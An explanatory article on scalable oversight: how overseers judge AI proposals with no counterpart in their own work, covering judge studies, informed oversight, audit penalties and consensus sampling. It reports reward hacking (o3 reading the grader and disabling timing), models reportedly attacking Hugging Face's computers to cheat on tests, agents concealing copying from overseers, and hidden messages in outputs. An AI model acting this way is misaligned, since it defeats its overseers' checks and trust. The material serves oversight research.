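# How to oversee AI proposals that match nothing the overseer produced

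## What does it mean for a proposal to have no counterpart?

A proposal is anything an AI system puts forward for acceptance, such as an answer, a reported error, an action or a plan. The overseer is the person or model that decides whether to accept it. For example, a programmer decides whether to merge an AI system's code change, and an operator decides whether to let an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks step by step with little supervision) take the action it has chosen.

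The decision is hardest when the system is better at the task than the overseer. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines it to cover systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow as the gap in ability widens. Researchers have proposed many oversight procedures, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production.

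The simplest check is a cross-check. The overseer compares the AI's output, item by item, with its own attempt at the task or with a reference such as an answer key. This works only on items that appear in both.

### Five problems against eight

Suppose an overseer reviews a change to a program that exports customer records, and lists five problems. A loop skips the last record, the dates come out in the wrong format, a variable has a misleading name, nothing handles an empty file, and one database query will be slow. An AI reviewer reads the same change separately and lists eight problems. Four of them are the loop, the dates, the name and the empty file. The AI does not mention the slow query. Its other four items are these:

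- two exports that run at the same moment can overwrite each other's file;
- the change relies on an obsolete library function;
- one of the program's automatic tests is unreliable, and the team should switch it off;
- the program should record who started each export.

A counterpart is an item in the overseer's own output, or in a reference the overseer holds, that addresses the same point as the proposal. A proposal is matched if it has a counterpart and unmatched otherwise. The AI's list therefore has four matched and four unmatched items. An unmatched item in a list of findings is called an extra finding.

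Sorting items this way takes some judgement. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) had ChatGPT-4 Turbo, by now an old model, review code changes that human reviewers had already commented on. They needed a middle category, "partially matched", for cases such as one where the human asked for the code to throw an exception and the model only suggested better error handling. The raters initially disagreed on 99 of the 447 human comments they looked for in the model's reviews.

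Most items in that study were also unmatched. The model reproduced 45 of the 447 human comments, or 103 counting partial matches, and 1,189 of its 1,290 comments matched nothing a human had written. Newer systems also miss most of what humans raise. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on changes to the instruction files that guide coding agents. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns, and the best AI reviewer recovered 3.9% of them. The AI reviewers commented far more than the humans on formatting and far less on what was missing. Even competent reviewers will have few comments in common if they look for different things.

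### What the comparison tells the overseer

When the overseer and the AI report the same problem, the overseer has some reason to believe it is real. That reason is weaker if both could have made the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they would have chosen the same wrong option a third of the time if they had picked at random. They did so about 60% of the time, and more often in pairs of more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 87% on its own legal questions.

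Suppose two models each answer 60% of such questions correctly and fail independently of each other. Both are right on 36% of the questions and both are wrong on 16%. If they choose their wrong answers at random, an answer they share is correct 87% of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, that falls to 79%, and it falls further if both fail on the same hard questions. A match is therefore still evidence that an answer is correct, but weaker evidence than the overseer might think. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, similarly found that agreement among repeated answers from a single model predicted correctness in every condition tested, but weakly.

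A conflict is more definite than a missing counterpart. Suppose the overseer had written that the loop runs once too often, and the AI had written that it stops one record early. At least one of them must be wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses this logic to test models on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower number, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the inconsistency alone doesn't show which.

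An overseer who forgets this last point and treats its own answers as the answer key will underrate a system stronger than itself. Kim and colleagues observed this when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Models more accurate than the judge scored below their true accuracy, because the judge marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Nothing in the overseer's list supports or contradicts the four extra findings, such as the claim that two exports can overwrite each other. A list of problems does not record what the reviewer examined and found sound, so the omission could mean that the overseer checked carefully and found no problem, or that it never checked. If the overseer had written "I checked simultaneous exports and they are safe", the AI's claim would have a counterpart that contradicts it.

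### Three explanations for an unmatched item

*The overseer missed something.* One code change in the study by Crupi and colleagues was meant to shorten two long lists of internet domains, one of renewed domains and one of failed ones. The line for the failed domains stored its result under the name of the renewed ones, so the program would have overwritten the renewed list and left the failed list at full length. The model reported the bug, but the human reviewers did not. Sometimes the overseer never looks in the right place. An expert quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which had scientists assess AI reviews of published papers, said that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code where the AI found an error. References also have gaps because users don't report every problem. *ReproRepo* (2026), which compares AI findings with the problems users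 report in research code, notes that a user may report only the first obstacle or fix a fault without telling anyone.

*The AI is mistaken.* In another review, the same model warned that an annotation was redundant because a second function already carried it, but that function did not carry it. The comment was specific and technically fluent, and read much like the correct one about the domain lists.

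*The AI steers towards a result the overseer would not endorse.* Training has left the system with this tendency, whatever goes on inside it.

Developers train many current models partly by reinforcement learning. The model tries out responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward may come from a program that runs tests, a human rater or another model. It is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers care about. For example, they may reward code for passing tests when they want code that works, or reward an answer for getting a good rating when they want it to be helpful.

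Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes an early case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover in front of it, so that the human observer believed it had succeeded. METR, which tests advanced models, describes a later case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that made the timing accurate. When asked ten times about one such plan, o3 answered each time that the plan did not match the user's intention.

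In the export example, the AI's recommendation to switch off a test as unreliable could have any of the three explanations. The test may be unreliable, the AI may have misread it, or the AI may have learned in training that fewer tests lead to higher scores.

Shah and colleagues distinguish the last two by what the system knows. They call it a mistake when the AI did not know that its output would lead to harm, and misalignment when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. They define knowing very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct and a sincere belief, produced by training, that a harmful action is good. The distinction matters because ordinary engineering practice, especially testing, handles mistakes reasonably well, whereas a system that pursues its own ends is an adversary. Its bad proposals are likely to appear where the overseer checks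 least, which is also where unmatched items come from.

More than one explanation can apply to the same proposal. An AI might report a real bug but suggest a fix that opens a security hole, so the overseer has to judge the report and the fix separately. For some items, the overseer can't reach any verdict. Crupi and colleagues set aside 23 of the 292 unmatched comments they inspected because judging them would have required deep knowledge of the project and its developers' intentions. The suggestion to record who started each export is similar, because its value depends on what the team wants from the program.

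### Why the size of the overlap does not settle it

An old statistical method extracts information from unmatched items. Ecologists estimate an animal population by capturing and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have borrowed the idea for code inspection. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that if many defects appear on only one inspector's list, the total is probably high and many remain undiscovered.

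If two lists of lengths n₁ and n₂ share m items, the basic estimate of the total is n₁ × n₂ / m. For the export program, that gives 5 × 8 / 4 = 10 problems. The two lists together contain nine, so about one would still be missing.

But this assumes every listed problem is real. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the corresponding error in ecology. A misread genetic sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody catches again, which inflates the estimate by adding to the count but never to the overlap. A false finding by the AI does the same. If all four extra findings are false, the AI's list has only four real items and the estimate drops to 5 × 4 / 4 = 5. The overseer would have to know which extra findings are real before using the formula, and that is what it was trying to find out. The method also assumes that the two reviewers search independently.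 Even if they do, two reviewers are too few for a good estimate; the 2014 study gives four inspectors as the minimum.

The overlap becomes informative again once somebody has confirmed the items by other means. METR searched one set of runs for reward hacking with both a check for suspiciously high scores and an AI monitor. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor found two more, and the score check found one more. Three of the five cases therefore had no counterpart in the other method's results, and METR concluded that its totals might be significant underestimates.

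### False acceptance and false rejection

An overseer can make two kinds of errors, accepting a bad proposal (a false acceptance) or rejecting a good one (a false rejection).

Suppose that, of the four extra findings, the overwriting bug is real and the suggestion about recording users is sound, but the function reported as obsolete is current and the test reported as unreliable works. An overseer who accepts all four makes two false acceptances, and one who rejects all four makes two false rejections. An overseer who accepts each with probability p makes, on average, 2p false acceptances and 2(1 − p) false rejections, which add up to two for any p. Because the cross-check returned the same result for all four items, a rule that uses nothing else can only exchange one kind of error for the other. To do better, the overseer needs other information about the individual items.

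However, the two errors are rarely equally harmful. If the overseer wrongly rejects the claim about the overwriting bug, customers are left with damaged files, while wrongly accepting the claim about the obsolete function wastes an hour on a pointless edit.

### Findings, actions and plans

The harm from a false acceptance depends largely on what kind of thing the AI proposes. An extra finding is the mildest case. It consists of one claim, usually about one place, and the overseer can examine it without judging the other seven. If the overseer accepts it wrongly, the programmer can normally restore the earlier version of the code.

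A novel action is a step the overseer had not considered, and the overseer must judge its consequences as well as the claim behind it. Some novel actions are brilliant, like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but others are harmful. Rogero recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and test sets, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given. Few overseers would have considered that as a way to finish a test.

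Whether anyone can reverse an action becomes important at this point. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simulated test environments described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), includes a task in which the agent has to reach its destination without changing its surroundings in a way it cannot undo. Outside a simulation, the overseer may not be able to rely on reversing an action. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks, two traditional ways to limit damage, might not work on AI agents.

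An unprecedented plan is the hardest kind of proposal to oversee. Its many steps depend on one another, and the combination can be new even if every step is familiar. In that case, approving the steps one at a time isn't enough to judge the plan. Even where it would be enough, small errors add up. An overseer who judges each step correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, gets all of a twenty-step plan right only about 36% of the time. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that, for systems whose behaviour nobody can fully anticipate, the scale of the output and the difficulty of evaluating complex products both limit human oversight. A plan is also harder to undo, because a flaw in the second step may not become apparent until the fifteenth, when much other work already depends on it.

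## Why is it hard to judge a proposal one did not think of?

An overseer that has produced nothing similar to a proposal can still try to judge it on its merits. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that this can fail even if the overseer is more intelligent than the system it oversees. He called this the informed oversight problem. It matters most in reinforcement learning, where a wrong score from the overseer reinforces the wrong behaviour.

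### When a score steers an agent well

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the problem formally. An agent A chooses an action y and receives a score B(y) from the overseer B. The overseer wants A to choose the action with the highest true value, U(y). Scoring achieves this if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A cannot predict whether the score is too high or too low. The action with the highest score is then also, as far as A can tell, the most valuable one.

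Suppose the agent can speed up the slow query in the export program in two ways, and the overseer would score the first method 7 and the second 6. If the agent knows nothing the overseer doesn't, it should choose the first. But suppose the agent has noticed that the first method occasionally drops a record, so its true value is 2. The agent can predict that the overseer's score will be 5 points too high, but if it maximises its score, it will still choose the first method.

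To judge a proposed action, the overseer needs to know whatever the agent knows about it, and being more intelligent than the agent doesn't guarantee that. While searching for an action, the agent may find an argument that the overseer would understand but never thinks of, or it may rely on a pattern it learned from millions of training examples.

### A copied essay and a one-way function

Christiano's own example, which William Saunders recounts in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, is plagiarism. The agent has to write an original critical analysis using a library so large that the overseer can look at only a small fraction of the books. If the agent copies from an obscure book, the overseer probably won't notice. The overseer might be able to write a better analysis itself, but to recognise the copy it would have to find the source, and only the agent knows which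 book that is.

The numerical example in the Arbital entry uses a one-way function O, such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The overseer wants a string y that equals O(111x) for some x. The agent can easily make one by picking any x, putting 111 in front and applying O. The overseer sees only y. If x has 100 binary digits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible inputs, and trying them all at a trillion per second would take 40 billion years. An overseer ten times as fast would still need 4 billion years. Because the overseer can't tell a valid string from a random one, it has to give both the same score, so the agent has no reason to make a valid one.

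An honest agent can solve this by giving the overseer x, which the overseer can check with a single computation. That no longer works if the overseer wants a string that does *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. An honest agent picks y at random but cannot show that it meets this requirement, because no short proof of that exists. A dishonest agent has a short proof that its own string fails the requirement. Plagiarism is similar, because a single book can prove copying but not originality. According to a comment on the Arbital entry, the overseer therefore needs a way to elicit the arguments against a proposal.

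Another example in the entry is a Sudoku with many solutions. The agent gives the overseer a few filled cells and claims they belong to a complete solution. The overseer solves the puzzle on its own and gets a different solution, but it can't tell from that solution whether the agent's cells fit into another one.

The overseer could refuse every proposal it doesn't understand. Christiano discussed this on the 80,000 Hours podcast, with the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. This rule is also unclear, because almost any action has some consequences the overseer understands and some it doesn't.

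Access to the agent's reasoning would solve the problem in principle, because the overseer could then use everything the agent knows. But according to the Arbital entry, the overseer would have to understand how the agent thinks.

### Paying the agent to explain itself

Christiano also suggested that the agent submit an explanation with each action. The agent's reward would be the overseer's score for the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the agent may do better by withholding an honest explanation if it would lower the action's score, and that the agent may choose actions because they are easy to explain well, even if they aren't good.

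Saunders proposes two changes. First, the overseer scores the action before reading the new explanation, though it can use all earlier ones. Second, it rewards only information it didn't already have. Suppose a copied essay earns 8 points if the overseer suspects nothing and 2 if it knows about the copying, while an original essay earns 6. Revealing how the copying works earns a bonus of 5, and explaining an original essay earns a bonus of 1.

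| What the agent does | Christiano's scheme | Saunders's scheme, first time | Saunders's scheme, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and hides it | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Copies and reveals it | 2 + 5 = 7 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| Writes an original essay and explains it | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

Under Christiano's scheme, the agent gets the highest reward by copying and hiding it, whereas under Saunders's it does best by revealing the trick. The overseer then knows what to look for, so original work gets the highest reward from then on. The agent gains nothing by saving the trick for later, because training treats each essay as a separate episode.

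This works only if the explanation helps expose other cases, as an account of how to disguise copied text would and "I copied page 40 of this book" would not. Saunders lists further weaknesses. Training becomes harder because each kind of explanation is rewarded only once. The agent may also learn a deceptive strategy well before it can explain it, and until then nobody can detect the deception. Some deceptive actions may have no general explanation at all. The scheme also gives the agent full reward for a deceptive action the first time, which is acceptable for an essay but not for an irreversible action.

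### Rare checks and heavy penalties

Saunders's other fix is meant to work even though the overseer will usually miss a bad action. The overseer needs only some chance of catching one, provided the penalty grows as that chance shrinks. Saunders takes the principle from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who applied it to criminal punishment in 1789.

Suppose the library holds a million books and the overseer compares each essay with 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The sample has a 0.1% chance of including the book the agent copied. If the penalty for detected copying is 10,000 points, a copied essay that would otherwise earn 8 has an expected reward of 0.999 × 8 − 0.001 × 10,000, or about −2. Original work earns 6, so an agent that understands the rules won't copy.

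If the check wrongly flags even one original essay in a thousand, original work has an expected reward of about −4, and the agent does best to write nothing. Saunders raises a related objection that an agent trying to avoid accidental copying might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because it could repeat one of the many books on Shakespeare. It would also prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hard to detect.

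Saunders would reduce these distortions by adjusting the penalty to each action's chance of detection, but the overseer rarely knows that chance. A conservative estimate would keep the deterrent and remove only part of the excess caution. The agent also has to understand the penalty in advance, because one that learned purely by trial and error would copy about 1,000 essays, on average, before its first penalty.

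Outside a library, it is less clear what the overseer should sample. Saunders suggests sampling random locations in the agent's memory, or random strings of text that might contain a useful hint. Most such strings would be garbage, and some might convince the overseer that a safe action is forbidden.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Both repairs assume that the overseer will recognise a flaw once it looks in the right place. Many people expect this because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it. Checking does take less work for a completed Sudoku, or for a mathematical proof in a language that software can check, but not for the partly filled Sudoku.

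Researchers can test whether checking an answer is much easier than producing one by using a judge, a language model that grades other models' work. They ask the judge to answer a question and then to grade another model's answer to it. If checking were much easier, the judge should grade well even on questions it got wrong.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, comparing how well they graded answers to questions they had and had not answered correctly themselves. The study measured grading with the F1 score, which is high if a judge accepts most of the correct answers and few of the wrong ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the judges scored 86 to 91 out of 100 where they had answered correctly and 33 to 55 where they had not.

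Much of this gap came from the mix of right and wrong answers the judges graded. The judges overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points, which lowers their accuracy a little when most answers are right and a lot when most are wrong. After Lin and colleagues controlled for whether the graded answer was correct, the correlation between answering and grading was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. So a model that answers well is not reliably a good judge, and the raw gap overstates how much worse a judge does on questions it can't answer.

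One test in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) avoids this complication. Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one, so a habit of approving could not help. Finance professionals wrote 160 of the questions, and the other 40 covered mathematics and reasoning. The table shows the judges' agreement with human experts as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

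| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it failed, no reference | Questions it failed, own answer as reference | Questions it failed, expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

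A current model would answer more of the questions than these older ones, but there are still questions it can't answer, and those are the ones on which it would oversee a stronger system. Most of the judges in the table did somewhat better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves, so checking an answer was a little easier than producing one, but far from easy enough to rely on.

In a cross-check, a judge uses its own answer as the reference. On questions the judge had failed, cross-checking lowered agreement for four of the five judges and helped none. Lin and colleagues found that cross-checking helped on their multiple-choice questions only when a judge could answer more than half of them. Otherwise, the judge's own errors misled it, as in the study by Kim and colleagues.

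### What a reference can and cannot do

The expert's answer restored most of the lost agreement, but it did so by giving judges something to compare each response with. The last column therefore measures how well judges compare answers and is weak evidence of how they would assess a new idea. A faulty reference can be worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges references that experts had deliberately made wrong, agreement fell to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference. References can also be wrong by accident. Of 40 that GPT-4 had written for an existing benchmark, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

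A judge may also disregard the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade by whatever reference they received. For each question, one answer matched the false reference and one did not, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%. Both models often rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so not all judges share this weakness, but larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones from the same family. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not remove the weakness.

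When the judges ignored a false reference, they had no way to know whether the reference or their own belief was mistaken. Lee and colleagues found that on questions the judges had answered wrongly, they graded about equally well whether the reference was the dataset's answer or their own wrong answer. Judges seem to override a reference mainly when they hold a firm belief about the answer, which would explain why expert answers helped so much on the finance questions. If so, a novel proposal is most likely to be wrongly rejected when it contradicts something the judge is sure of.

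A correct reference can also mislead a judge if the task has many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in summaries of news articles. Access to the article made the judges' complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A good summary can contain a true statement that the reference leaves out, and a judge that treats the reference as complete will count the statement as an error.

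Seeing the original article helped judges much more than being more capable did. Kumar and colleagues tested whether judges could tell if claims agreed with their sources. They scored each judge by averaging the share of faulty claims it caught and the share of sound ones it passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775, although the judges differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17. This is a small example of the informed oversight problem, because a more capable judge could not make up for the missing information. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

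Feedback from an uninformed judge can be worse than none. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its text on the advice of a judge that could not see the instructions the text had to follow. The share of requirements the text met fell from 84% to 70%. When they simply told the model to revise, the share reached 87%.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Code review is a more practical test of whether an AI can judge work it didn't produce. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 patches (small code changes) that AI agents had written to fix problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Three current models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, reviewed every patch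 at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but could not see the official fix or the stricter tests.

| Reviewer | False acceptances, low / medium / high effort | False rejections, low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

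More effort helped, but every reviewer still accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. About one in six Django patches that pass the usual tests is wrong. At that rate, 83% of patches are correct before review, and 91% of those Opus accepts after reviewing at high effort are correct.

Opus also remembered many of the official fixes from its training, which gave it something to compare those patches with, but this did not help it. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the full official fix, and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, but the problems it remembered may also have been harder to review.

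Reviewers sometimes accepted a wrong patch even after identifying its defect. Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 named the defect in their comments and another 64 named it in part. A further 146 reviews named the defect and rejected the patch, so reviewers that fully identified the defect still accepted the patch 43% of the time. A critic, a model that assesses another model's proposal, could have added little to what these reviewers had already written.

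Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may check behaviour that the original problem report did not require, so a reviewer could see the difference and rightly decide that it didn't matter. The report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches. At high effort, Opus and Sonnet each accepted one of these six and Haiku accepted two, far lower rates than on the full set. Six patches are too few for a reliable error rate, and AI models classified which behaviour the reports required without a human check.

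## What is lost by accepting only what several models agree on?

An overseer that can't judge a proposal itself could consult several AI models and accept only what they agree on. It would lose any proposal that only one model would make, however good. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) turns this reliance on agreement into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee.

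Consensus sampling targets harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. A picture of a horse can contain a hidden credit card number, and a long program can contain a security hole. Hiding messages in ordinary-looking content is called steganography, and some forms of it are provably undetectable from the content alone. The procedure therefore uses the probability that each model would produce the output. In a talk titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) points out that people can't say how likely they would have been to draw a particular picture of a cat, but a generative model can compute such a probability, even for another model's output.

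### How the procedure works

The overseer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce a candidate.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this candidate.
3. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k.
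4. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to that ratio, or else start a new round.

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the procedure abstains, meaning it returns no output. The table shows four candidates for k = 3 and s = 2.

| Probabilities under the three models | Mean of the two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 90% |
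| 0.30, 0.30, 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 75% |
| 0.30, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 1% |
| 0.30, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |

When s = 1, a single model can rule out a candidate that the other two support, because only the smallest probability counts, but it can't when s = 2.

Consensus sampling is more lenient than a cross-check in one respect. Suppose a second AI reviewer misses the overwriting bug in the export program today but would report it in one run out of five. A comparison of the reviewers' lists leaves the bug unmatched, but consensus sampling takes into account what the second reviewer could have written. However, it uses the probabilities of exact texts, so two models that describe the same bug in different words may each give the other's wording a low probability.

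### Why the risk stays bounded

A model's risk is the probability that it produces an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the mean risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody has written down.

The proof starts with the chance of drawing a particular output in a given round, which is the mean of the probabilities the k models assign to it. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio cancels that mean and leaves the mean of the s smallest probabilities, which is the chance that the round returns the output. The s safest models can't have a lower mean for that output, because no group of s models can. Adding up over all unsafe outputs shows that one round returns something unsafe with a probability no greater than the mean risk of the s safest models. Over R rounds, the probability is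 at most R times that mean risk.

This bound stays the same however badly the remaining models behave, even if they collude. But it is only useful if the safe models almost never cause the harm. Suppose R is 10. If a safe model hides a message once in a billion outputs, the bound is one in 100 million. If users can trick a safe model into harmful answers 5% of the time, the bound is 50%. Kalai gives this as the reason for aiming the method at hidden messages and back doors.

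The guarantee also applies to each output separately. An unsafe model can influence only which of the R candidates comes out, if any, so it can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits per output. With R = 4, that is about 2.3 bits, so leaking a 67-bit secret would take at least 29 outputs.

### How often it abstains

Let Z be the chance that a round ends in acceptance. It is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the mean of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to each output. Z is 1 if all the models are identical and 0 if every output has a probability of zero under at least s of them. The procedure abstains if none of the R rounds ends in acceptance, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R.

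Four rounds leave a 6% chance of abstention if Z is 0.5, but a 96% chance if Z is 0.01. Reaching 6% when Z is 0.01 takes 276 rounds, which raises the bound the overseer must accept from four times the safe models' risk to 276 times.

There is a limit to how far a minority of unsafe models can lower Z, and it depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two probabilities they assign to each output. If two of three models are safe and overlap by at least 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the chance of abstention is at most 0.9^R.

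Kalai and colleagues tested the procedure on images. Two of the three sources were the same ordinary image model, and the third used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none on 30 prompts, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 23%, 10% and 0% with two, three and four. Z is one half here, so the formula gives 50%, 25%, 13% and 6%, a reasonable fit for so few prompts. The test was easy because the two safe sources overlapped completely and the unsafe source gave its own pictures a probability of one.

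### The lone genius

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard unique or superior outputs. They argue that this loss is inherent, because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. They write that it looked like the most elegant option at the time but turned out years later to contain a back door planted by the National Security Agency.

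In the setting Kalai and colleagues study, the safety guarantee limits a rule's risk to a multiple of the safer models' risk. Suppose only one of three models would ever produce a certain output, and a rule sometimes accepts it. If the output is unsafe, the rule has a positive risk even though the other two models have none, so its risk exceeds any multiple of theirs. Making an exception for a brilliant proposal that only one model would produce therefore provably breaks the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule has both a lower worst-case risk and a lower abstention rate than their own.

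But the theorem assumes that the overseer knows nothing about the output except its probabilities. If one model proves a result that the others could not, proof-checking software can confirm the proof regardless of which model found it. The overseer can then avoid the loss, at least where correctness is concerned. A correct proof could still carry a hidden message in its variable names.

Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to combine consensus with a check. They would take a small model that is unlikely to produce hidden content and restrict its outputs to valid proofs. In principle, the check would ensure correctness, and the small model's probabilities would limit hidden content. The small model would hardly ever find a valid proof unaided, so how to sample one is a problem for future work.

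The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG is an intermediate case. In 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed from its design that a back door was possible. They could not tell whether anyone held the key, but the possibility was reason enough to avoid the generator.

### What agreement rules discard in practice

Software bugs are a good test of the lone-genius argument because a reviewer can often demonstrate a bug by triggering it. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had ten AI models search 20 software projects, and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched one of those bugs. AI judges, instructed to demonstrate each bug on real input, confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings they examined. When a human grader and the judges both reached a verdict, they agreed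 93% of the time. A rule that accepted only matches would have rejected mostly real bugs. The models tended to find similar bugs, though, so these findings were not the work of lone geniuses.

Requiring AI reviewers to agree can exclude many correct findings. Two reviews described in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found 85 real errors between them, but only 35 of those errors appeared in both.

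Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, measured the loss more directly. They had eight models list the chemicals, diseases, genes and similar items named in biomedical texts, then compared the lists with human annotations. Items that only one model listed were correct 27% of the time, compared with 94% for items that all eight listed. The table shows the results of different acceptance rules on a held-out part of the data. The last column leaves out items that all eight models missed.

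| Rule | Accepted items that were correct | Correct items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 8 models agree | 69% | 84% |
| At least 4 agree | 80% | 48% |
| At least 6 agree | 87% | 29% |
| All 8 agree | 95% | 13% |
| Trained scorer | 94% | 59% |

Most items that only one model produced were wrong here, so requiring a second model to agree discarded only 16% of the correct items, while requiring unanimity discarded 87%. The trained scorer combined the pattern of agreement with simple facts about each item, such as its length and type. It accepted over four times as many correct items as the unanimity rule, with nearly the same accuracy. Using even weak evidence about each item can therefore recover many of the correct ones that agreement alone discards, although the scorer needed labelled training examples from the same datasets.

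Requiring models to agree rejects fewer correct proposals when they judge a given proposal than when they each produce their own. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three AI judges assessed written proofs. Requiring all three to pass a proof, rather than two, raised the share of passed proofs that were correct by 11 percentage points but lowered the share of correct proofs that passed by 13.5 points.

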